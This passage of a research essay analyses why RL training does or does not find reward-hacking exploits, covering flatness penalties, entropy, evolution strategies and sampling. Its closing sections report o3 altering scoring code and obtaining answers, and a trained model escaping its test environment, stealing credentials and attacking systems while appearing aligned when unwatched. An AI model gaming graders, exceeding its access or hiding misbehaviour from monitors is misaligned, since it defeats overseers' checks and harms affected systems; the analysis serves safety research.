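The reward and the exploit are the same in both rows. The penalty stops learning only where the policy is very sensitive to its weights, and it would also stop an honest behavior with the same sensitivity. If the agent with k = 200 started with the exploit at 50% probability, the penalty would not hold it back, and that probability would climb towards 100%. The success of gradient regularization on GSM8K therefore suggests that models reached those exploits through sensitive directions in weight space. It doesn't show that exploits are generally reached this way, or that narrow rewards are the cause.

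Ackermann and colleagues warn that their method may favor flat but incorrect maxima of the proxy. They write that if a proxy has such maxima, gradient regularization could even cause reward hacking, and watching the gradient during training could be misleading. They didn't see this in their experiments and know of no proxy with such maxima. But the early exit is plausibly such a maximum, since an agent that has fully learned it is on a plateau.

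It is also unclear why reference resets help. On the summarization task, they increased the share of summaries that the larger reward model preferred to human-written ones from 62.2% to 78.1% for Pythia 1B, and from 54.1% to 70.2% for a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters. They made almost no difference for a Qwen model three times that size.

In theory, training to convergence k times with a KL penalty of strength β, with a reset after each round, gives the same policy as training once with a strength of β/k. The researchers compared five rounds at a strength of 0.3 with a single run at 0.06. The proxy rewards were about equal, but training with resets gave a much higher true reward. Two policies with the same proxy reward can therefore differ a lot in true reward depending on how they were trained. The researchers credit flatness, but resets may also help by keeping the policy close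 to a good region found in an earlier round, which is the reason they give in another comparison.

### Plain training has a much weaker penalty

Only the column without regularization tests the optimistic argument, because those models had just whatever bias toward flatness training has by itself. That bias was not enough to stop them from hacking the judge. Since the researchers chose tasks where hacking was likely, the column doesn't show how often models trained without regularization hack rewards in general.

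The explicit penalty is also much stronger than the implicit one. Barrett and Dherin's implicit penalty has a coefficient of η/4, which is 0.00000125 at the learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁶ that Ackermann and colleagues used with their method. The explicit penalty in the maths experiments has a coefficient of 0.0005, which is 400 times as large. This ratio is only a rough guide, because Ackermann and colleagues trained with Adam, for which the implicit formula doesn't hold exactly. Still, a result with the explicit penalty is little evidence that the implicit penalty has the same effect when it is hundreds of times weaker.

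Methods designed to produce flatness are new in this area. *Flat-RLVR* describes itself as the first attempt to use sharpness-aware minimization when training language models after pre-training. Developers also disagree on whether to keep the KL penalty. Ackermann and colleagues note that the teams behind GLM-4.5 and Olmo 3 dropped it, while the team behind Kimi K2 kept it.

### Penalties on single tokens

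*Greedy-Advantage-Aware RLHF* penalizes tokens with a disproportionately large benefit rather than the slope in the weights. At each position, the algorithm estimates how much better the model's most probable token is than one sampled from the model. The penalty is larger when the model already gives the token a high probability.

To test this, the author imagined a philosophy chatbot whose human raters all admired Nietzsche. The sentiment classifier normally gave scores between about −0.5 and 0.5, but any text containing "Nietzsche" got 1. The author trained 50 GPT-2 agents with the new method and 50 with conventional RLHF, all on the same opening phrase. The bonus word appeared in 85% of the conventional agents' outputs and 26% of the other agents' outputs. Without the bonus, the two groups had about the same sentiment score, so the penalty did not reduce the agents' measured ability.

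The training curves are less reassuring than the final percentages, because the penalized agents stayed below 0.5 for most of training but towards the end rose into the range that can only be reached with the bonus word. The penalty may therefore only have slowed the exploit, and longer runs would be needed to find out.

A commenter worried that the experiment suits the algorithm too well, because the exploit is a single word and the algorithm pushes down one token at a time. If two different words each earned the bonus, the algorithm might suppress them in turn, or probability might move from one to the other. The commenter suggested using one reward model as the proxy and another as the true reward, as Gao, Schulman and Hilton did. The author had not tuned the settings to this experiment, though, since they came from an earlier test with a different prompt and word.

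Another exchange was about wireheading, where an agent seizes control of its own reward signal. The author expects such a policy to be very sharp even if the idea behind it is simple. If wireheading takes five exact actions, an agent that gets only four right receives little reward. A commenter replied that a strong preference for robust policies would produce either an unintelligent agent or wireheading with error correction. An agent with error correction would lose little reward from a mistake, like the coding agent that corrects a mistyped exit code.

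### Flattening the reward over images

Image generators provide a test in which the shape of the reward over behaviors directly affects training. Many methods for fine-tuning them backpropagate the reward model's gradient through the image into the generator's weights. Unlike the policy gradient for text, these updates depend on how the score would change if the output, here the pixels, changed slightly.

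Kim and Sim, in *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models*, compare hacking of this kind to adversarial examples. Diffusion models create an image by removing noise in many small steps, and fine-tuning can push them towards images that score well but look worse. Kim and Sim replace the reward of an image x with the lowest reward nearby:

min r(x + e) for ‖e‖ < ρ

They approximate this by moving the pixels a distance ρ in the direction that lowers the score fastest. They also shift the generator's weights in the direction that lowers the score fastest, as sharpness-aware minimization does. Each change helped on its own, and combining them worked best.

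They first tracked the reward model's sharpness while fine-tuning Stable Diffusion 1.5. Sharpness had a correlation of −0.80 with image quality as scored by PickScore and −0.67 as scored by ImageReward, two other reward models used as proxies for human judgment. As in the Pythia run, the measurements come from successive stages of training, so any two quantities that changed steadily over time would be correlated.

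The largest improvement was for a fine-tuning method called AlignProp:

| Version | Score used in training | PickScore | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original generator | 23.57 | 20.55 | −0.069 |
| AlignProp | 24.93 | 20.21 | 0.032 |
| AlignProp with flattening | 32.02 | 21.53 | 0.528 |

AlignProp alone raised the training score but lowered PickScore, which is a mild sign of hacking. With flattening, all three scores rose, the training score most. So besides holding the generator back from exploiting the reward model, flattening made training much better at raising the training score, perhaps because the smoothed slopes were more useful to follow. Some of the gain in quality could come from that.

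People preferred the images made with flattening in 57% to 68% of comparisons across two larger generators and two fine-tuning methods. Only 17 people evaluated the images, and Kim and Sim treat the result as supporting evidence. The study is good evidence that smoothing the reward over behaviors can help when training follows the reward's slope, but it is less informative about language models.

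### Noise in the weights

Evolution strategies favor broad regions because they raise the average return of many altered networks. *Evolution Strategies at Scale* (Qiu, Gan and colleagues, 2025) was the first paper to apply them to all the weights of language models with billions of parameters, using only 30 altered copies of the model per round.

To look for reward hacking, they trained Qwen 2.5 7B to answer questions concisely. The reward depended only on length:

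−|length of the answer − length of the shortest correct answer|

One paper compared evolution strategies with GRPO, a policy-gradient method that scores each attempt relative to other attempts at the same prompt. With a weak KL penalty or none, GRPO sometimes produced short strings of meaningless symbols. The paper's table averages four runs per setting, excluding the models that hacked the reward.

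| Method | Average reward | KL from the original model | Reward hacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, no KL penalty | 0.867 | 0.861 | In some runs |
| GRPO, penalty 0.01 | 0.871 | 1.354 | In some runs |
| GRPO, penalty 0.0167 | 0.911 | 1.591 | None seen |
| Evolution strategies, noise 0.001 | 0.889 | 0.274 | None seen |
| Evolution strategies, noise 0.0015 | 0.919 | 0.813 | None seen |

Evolution strategies reached similar rewards, stayed closer to the original model and did not hack the reward, all without a KL penalty. But this sample of eight runs is small. Even if each run had a 25% chance of hacking the reward, there would be a 10% chance that none of the eight did.

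Qiu and colleagues suggest that a hacked solution usually isn't surrounded by good solutions in weight space, so averaging over altered copies disfavors it. They present this smoothing of the landscape as a hypothesis and say it still lacks direct evidence. The exploit in their test is an odd fit for this explanation because nonsense is a very broad optimum in the behavior landscape. If the shortest correct answer is "Red", any three-character string earns the full reward, and with 95 printable characters, there are 857,375 such strings. The experiment doesn't show that the exploit was sharp in the weights.

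A simpler explanation, part of which Qiu and colleagues mention, is that the two methods explore differently. GRPO samples tokens at random, so it occasionally produces a nonsense answer that earns reward, and training reinforces that answer. Their version of evolution strategies always takes each model's most probable token, so a nonsense answer with a probability of 1% never appears unless noise in the weights makes it the top choice. Training with evolution strategies could miss the exploit because the models never produce it, whatever the shape of the landscape around it.

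Some evidence supports the claim that evolution strategies find broader regions. *Continual Reinforcement Learning with Neuroevolution* (2026) measured how far a policy's weights can move before it stops solving its task, in simple control problems and small grid worlds. The typical distance was 2.2 to 5.7 times as large for evolution strategies as for PPO, depending on the definition of failure. But the study did not compare exploits with honest solutions. And adding noise at the level used in training to Dailey and colleagues' final language models made nearly every altered copy worse.

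Critics of the smoothing explanation see no reason why exploits should be brittle to changes in the weights. With little noise, evolution strategies estimate the same gradient as ordinary reinforcement learning, so any difference in which solutions they find must come from the size of the noise. One could test the explanation by adding increasing noise to the weights of hacking and honest policies with equal rewards and comparing how quickly their returns fall. If exploits are brittle, the hacking policies' returns should fall faster.

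## Other reasons training may miss or find a narrow exploit

A trained agent may lack an exploit for reasons unrelated to flat minima. It may never have encountered the exploit during training, noise in its actions may have repeatedly disrupted the exploit, or learning it may have made the agent worse at other tasks. These are better reasons for optimism than flatness, because they depend on how few behaviors earn the reward or how few situations the exploit works in.

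### Exploits that never come up

Policy-gradient training updates the weights using only behaviors the agent has produced. Suppose a glitch in a game would earn a million points. Until the agent triggers it, training proceeds exactly as if the glitch did not exist.

If an exploit has a one-in-a-million chance of occurring on each attempt, the agent needs a million attempts on average to get the first reward from it. The chance that it has occurred at least once is about 10% after 100,000 attempts, 63% after a million and 95% after three million.

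This protection depends on how rarely the agent's current policy produces the exploit. Steepness makes no difference, and neither does length by itself. An exploit that takes 20 exact tokens has a probability of about one in a million if the agent gives each token a probability of 0.5, but 12% if it gives each a probability of 0.9.

Learning can also be slow after the first reward. In the earlier softmax example, where only the exploit earns anything, gradient flow takes a training time (number of steps multiplied by learning rate) of about 1/p to raise the exploit's probability from p to ½. The training time is 108 when the probability starts at 1%, and about a million when it starts at one in a million. In the second case, half of that time passes before the probability has doubled.

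Razin and colleagues prove two related results. When each output has its own logit and the reward model scores one output far enough above all the others, training needs a time of at most the order of 1/p to learn that output. For language models in general, the time to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount is at least a constant times

V^(−1/3)

where V is the variance of the reward across the starting model's outputs, averaged over the training prompts. The lower the variance, the longer training needs.

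In experiments, they trained a language model with 2.8 billion parameters on seven different reward functions. After one pass through the data, the reward variance at the start had a correlation of 0.98 with the gain in the reward used for training. A reward function that ranked every pair of outputs correctly but gave them all similar scores led to much slower progress than less accurate ones. Seven is a small sample, but the result agrees with the theory.

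Low reward variance protects against an exploit only if nearly all other behaviors earn the same reward. If honest programs pass 30% of the time, the variance is 0.21 and the model can learn quickly. Whether it learns the exploit then depends on how the exploit competes with honest programs.

### Competition with honest solutions

At the start of training in the opening example, the model wrote correct programs 30% of the time, the early exit 1% of the time and faulty programs 69% of the time. Suppose each text has its own logit, and the faulty programs are 690 texts with a probability of 0.001 each. Correct programs and the early exit both earn a reward of 1. The table shows the result of gradient flow at the point when 95% of attempts pass.

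| Correct programs at the start | Correct programs at the end | Early exit at the end |
|---|---|---|
| One text with a probability of 0.30 | 94.9% | 0.08% |
| 300 texts with a probability of 0.001 each | 2.6% | 92.4% |

The rewards and the starting totals are the same in both rows. But the logit of a passing text rises in proportion to its own probability, so the most probable passing text becomes even more probable relative to the others. In the second row, the early exit starts out ten times as likely as any single correct program, and it comes to dominate even though correct programs together start out 30 times as likely as the exit. A short exploit with one standard form has this advantage over long programs that can be written in many ways.

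Real networks don't learn each text separately. Rewarding one correct program also makes similar programs more likely, which helps honest solutions to the extent that they are similar to each other. The second row is therefore an extreme case.

Training also reinforces an exploit less on tasks the agent can already do honestly than on tasks where its honest attempts usually fail. When the algorithm subtracts the average reward from each attempt's reward, a passing attempt gets a weight of 0.02 if 98% of attempts pass and 0.98 if only 2% do.

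### Noise that spoils or finds an exploit

Random noise in numerical actions lowers the return from a narrow peak. If the peak has height 1 and width w = 0.01, and the noise has standard deviation s = 1, a policy aimed exactly at the exploit gets only 1% of the exploit's full reward.

Noise can even push training off a narrow peak it has already reached. When Wang, Herbert and Gao started training their simulated quadrotor from the optimal policy, the return dropped after one epoch and never recovered.

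As noted earlier, training may shrink the noise, which removes the protection against narrow peaks. Whether it does so depends on how close the policy is to the peak. If the average action is a distance m from the peak, the expected return is

(w/√(w² + s²)) · exp(−m²/(2(w² + s²)))

This rises with s when m is greater than √(w² + s²) and falls with s when m is smaller. So if nothing else earns reward, an algorithm that learns the noise level as well as the average action will widen its search while it is far from the exploit and narrow it once it is close. By the time s has fallen to 0.01, the limit on the return has risen from 1% to 71%.

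The agent also relies on noise to find the exploit. With s = 1 and an average action 2 away from the peak, about one attempt in 900 lands within 0.01 of it. With s = 0.1, almost none do. Reducing the noise therefore makes the exploit harder to find, but increases the average reward from it once the agent has found it.

### Entropy in language models

For a policy that chooses among tokens, the usual measure of randomness is entropy:

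−Σ π(a) log π(a)

where π(a) is the probability of token a. Entropy is zero when one token is certain. Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, report that it usually collapses when language models learn from verifiable rewards. They trained a model with 7 billion parameters on about 17,000 maths problems and traced the collapse mainly to tokens from attempts that scored above average. Reinforcing those tokens concentrates probability on them.

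*What Broke & Why* (2026) describes the same process in a search agent, whose entropy fell from 0.188 to 0.070 over 250 steps as it stopped exploring. If each token were a choice between two options, the probability of the less likely one would have fallen from about 5% to about 1%.

Such a collapse can keep an agent from ever finding an exploit. Suppose the agent makes 1,000 attempts per step, and each attempt initially has a one-in-a-million chance of using the exploit. If that probability stays the same, the agent has a 95% chance of trying the exploit within 3,000 steps. If the collapse halves the probability every 100 steps, the agent has only about a 13% chance of ever trying it, however long training lasts. But if the agent has already learned the exploit, the collapse makes honest alternatives just as hard to rediscover.

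Developers can counteract the collapse by adding an entropy bonus to the reward. *Understanding the Impact of Entropy on Policy Optimization* (Ahmed, Le Roux and colleagues, 2018) reports a test of this in a grid of 25 squares with a small reward in one corner and a larger one in another. The gradients were computed exactly, so sampling error did not affect the results. Without the bonus, training ended at the smaller reward from about 25% of random starting points. No runs ended there with a bonus that faded during training.

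At the poorer solution in that grid, none of the directions the researchers sampled in weight space improved the return, but many did once they added an entropy bonus. The larger reward could equally be an exploit, so an entropy bonus can also help training leave an honest policy for an exploit that earns more.

The effect also depends on the task. Ahmed and colleagues found that training with more noise on two simulated robots, Hopper and Walker, produced final policies whose average reward was 2 to 8 times as high. On a third, HalfCheetah, final rewards were similar at all noise levels.

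An entropy bonus can affect robustness even after it has been phased out. Hosseinkhan Boucher, Semeraro and Mathelin (2025), in *Evidence on the Regularisation Properties of Maximum-Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to control two chaotic systems. They used five bonus levels, including zero, with ten agents at each level, and phased out the bonus over the first quarter of training. When they later added noise to the observations, agents trained with a moderate bonus lost less performance than those trained without one. On one system larger bonuses helped further, but on the other the largest bonus made the agents less robust. As in Lee and Yoon's experiments, the tasks contained no exploit.

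In language models, the evidence on entropy bonuses is mixed. Razin and colleagues note that the bonuses often don't noticeably help, because so many outputs are possible. Jin and colleagues used a bonus that grows while entropy is below its starting level and shrinks otherwise. Entropy stayed near that level, and accuracy on a set of competition problems ended up higher than without the bonus. The collapse is therefore avoidable, but a model that keeps exploring can also find more exploits.

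### One network for many situations

The same weights produce an agent's behavior on every task, so learning an exploit for one task can damage performance on others. Suppose there are 1,000 tasks, and honest programs pass 60% of the time on each. An exploit always passes on one task and never on the other 999. If each increase in its probability on that one task also causes a fraction κ of that increase on every other task, the average return rises only if

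0.4 > 999 × 0.6 × κ

This requires κ below about 0.0007, so the network must confine the exploit almost perfectly to its own task. As with the rare triggers discussed earlier, this is difficult only if the task closely resembles the others.

This protection applies to exploits that work in few situations, whatever the shape of the reward within each one. For an exploit that works everywhere, shared weights have the opposite effect, because each success on one task makes the exploit more likely on all of them.

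A general tendency to exploit can also spread, even if no particular exploit works everywhere. In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) built eight settings in which a model can score highly by doing something unintended, such as inventing missing data or recording invalid sales. They compared four pairs of open models before and after reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks. In every pair, the model exploited the settings more often after this training, with relative increases from 32% to 170%.

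All of these models had trained on maths and coding problems. Exploit rates rose by an average of 301% in the coding settings and 43% in the others. Some of the models had trained on broader tasks too, so the 43% isn't a pure measure of transfer. Some earlier models were too weak to make progress in the harder settings, so part of the increase may reflect greater ability rather than a greater tendency to cheat. The researchers also acknowledge that the tendency could have come from ordinary reasoning practice, even if the models never exploited anything in training.

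### How a rare exploit becomes likely

The sampling calculations depend on the exploit's starting probability, which prior knowledge can greatly increase. Before reinforcement learning begins, a language model has usually been trained on a lot of text about software, tests and grading. If this raises an exploit's probability from one in a million to 1%, the average number of attempts needed to get the first reward drops from a million to 100. Jose and Stastny's synthetic documents, described earlier, sped up hacking in a similar way.

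Information in the task itself can have the same effect. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reports tests of OpenAI's reasoning model o3. The model cheated in 0.7% of runs on HCAST, a broad set of mostly software tasks. It cheated more than 43 times as often on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, which implies a rate of at least 30%. On one RE-Bench task, it eventually cheated in every run.

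METR's leading explanation is that o3 could see the whole scoring function on RE-Bench, which made the function easier to bypass and may have given o3 the idea. The RE-Bench tasks may also have been harder, which fits the earlier point that exploits have the greatest advantage where honest work fails. METR also used different software to run the model on the two sets of tasks, so the comparison doesn't isolate either cause.

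Partial rewards can lead an agent to an exploit that it would almost never hit by chance. Suppose an exploit takes six consecutive steps, and the agent gets each one right with probability 0.1. If only the complete sequence earns a reward, the first reward takes a million attempts on average. If each correct step earns a little, the agent can learn the steps one at a time, finding each new one in about ten attempts. A test suite that gives credit for each test passed may provide such a path to an exploit that defeats the whole suite.

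Simple exploits can also lead to more serious ones. Anthropic describes a controlled experiment on how specification gaming, as this behavior is also called, can in principle develop into more concerning behavior. An exploit may therefore be much more likely later in training than at the start.

Longer training gives the agent more chances to find an exploit, and large training environments contain more than one flaw. If an environment has 10,000 exploits, each with a one-in-a-million chance of being found on a given attempt, the agent will hit one about once every 100 attempts. Sampling therefore gives much less protection against exploits as a whole than it may give against any particular narrow one.

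### Search and reasoning at run time

An agent that considers many options before acting can find behaviors that its learned policy would rarely produce directly. For example, an agent that acts on its policy's first proposal might use an exploit 0.1% of the time. If it instead generates 1,000 proposals, checks them against the grader and submits the best, there is a 63% chance that at least one of them is the exploit.

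The hybrid systems that Millidge predicts in the Conjecture post usually have a learned policy that suggests promising actions and a planner that searches from there. The planner can also use a learned estimate of each position's value instead of searching every line to the end. Millidge regards step-by-step written reasoning in language models as a very basic form of direct optimization.

He thinks that most of the danger comes from systems that optimize directly, rather than from larger versions of purely generative models, so his argument that amortized systems are safer applies only partly to the systems he expects. A hybrid system keeps some protection, because a planner that starts from the policy's suggestions will seldom examine an exploit that the policy gives a one-in-a-million probability. More search weakens this protection, as does reasoning that directs the search towards the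 grader.

Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues tested whether more reasoning leads to more exploits. They compared low and high reasoning effort in six models, and all six exploited their settings more often overall at high effort. But the error bars overlapped for three of them, and every model had at least one setting where more reasoning reduced the rate. Two Claude models exploited the settings at least as often with no reasoning as with high effort. Reasoning can evidently help a model find an exploit or decide against one, so a model that reasons longer doesn't necessarily search harder for reward.

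Reasoning also takes place during training. If it makes an exploit more common among the sampled attempts, training can reinforce both the exploit and the reasoning that led to it. Later attempts may then need less search to find the exploit.

### Exploits in frontier models

METR's results are indirect evidence about training, because o3 received no reward for its scores in those tests. METR infers that the model learned to cheat in similar training environments and then did the same in the tests. The exploits included changing the scoring code and obtaining existing answers. METR gives no overall rates for other models but saw similar behavior in Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o1.

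Not knowing what users want doesn't explain this behavior well. After one exploit, METR asked o3 ten times whether its plan followed the user's intentions, and it answered "no" every time. In another test, the prompt presented the task as helping scientists with research that had real consequences, and o3 still planned to cheat in 14 of 20 runs. Telling it not to cheat made almost no difference. METR knows of only one comparable case among the people who attempted its tasks, even though they were paid for high scores.

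An experiment at Anthropic provides more direct evidence. In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) trained a model the size of Claude Opus with large-scale reinforcement learning on 80 production environments that they knew were exploitable. The model learned to exploit them. In later simulations, it also broke out of its test environment, stole credentials and attacked other systems to obtain an answer key. The checkpoint from before this training never made such unauthorized attacks.

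Qi and colleagues give no rate of reward hacking in their summary of the results. They chose vulnerable environments, so the experiment doesn't show how often exploits survive in normal training, where Anthropic tries to prevent and detect them. They think it plausibly shows what a real training run would look like without that effort. The experiment also bears on the argument about shared weights, because training spread a willingness to do whatever the grader would reward. In tests with no clear grader and no reward for misbehaving, the model appeared aligned.

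Developers can reduce the reward for exploits they detect, but this may leave the rarer ones. Suppose the agent initially uses an obvious exploit in 1% of attempts and a subtle one in one in a million. If a monitor catches only the obvious exploit, penalizing it leaves the subtle one as the only exploit still rewarded, and training may then run long enough to find it. METR warns that training against a monitor can produce cheating that is harder to detect, and suggests using the monitor to find flaws in the scoring code and then fixing them. Fixing a flaw removes the reward for exploiting it, whether the agent reaches the exploit by luck, by small steps or by search.
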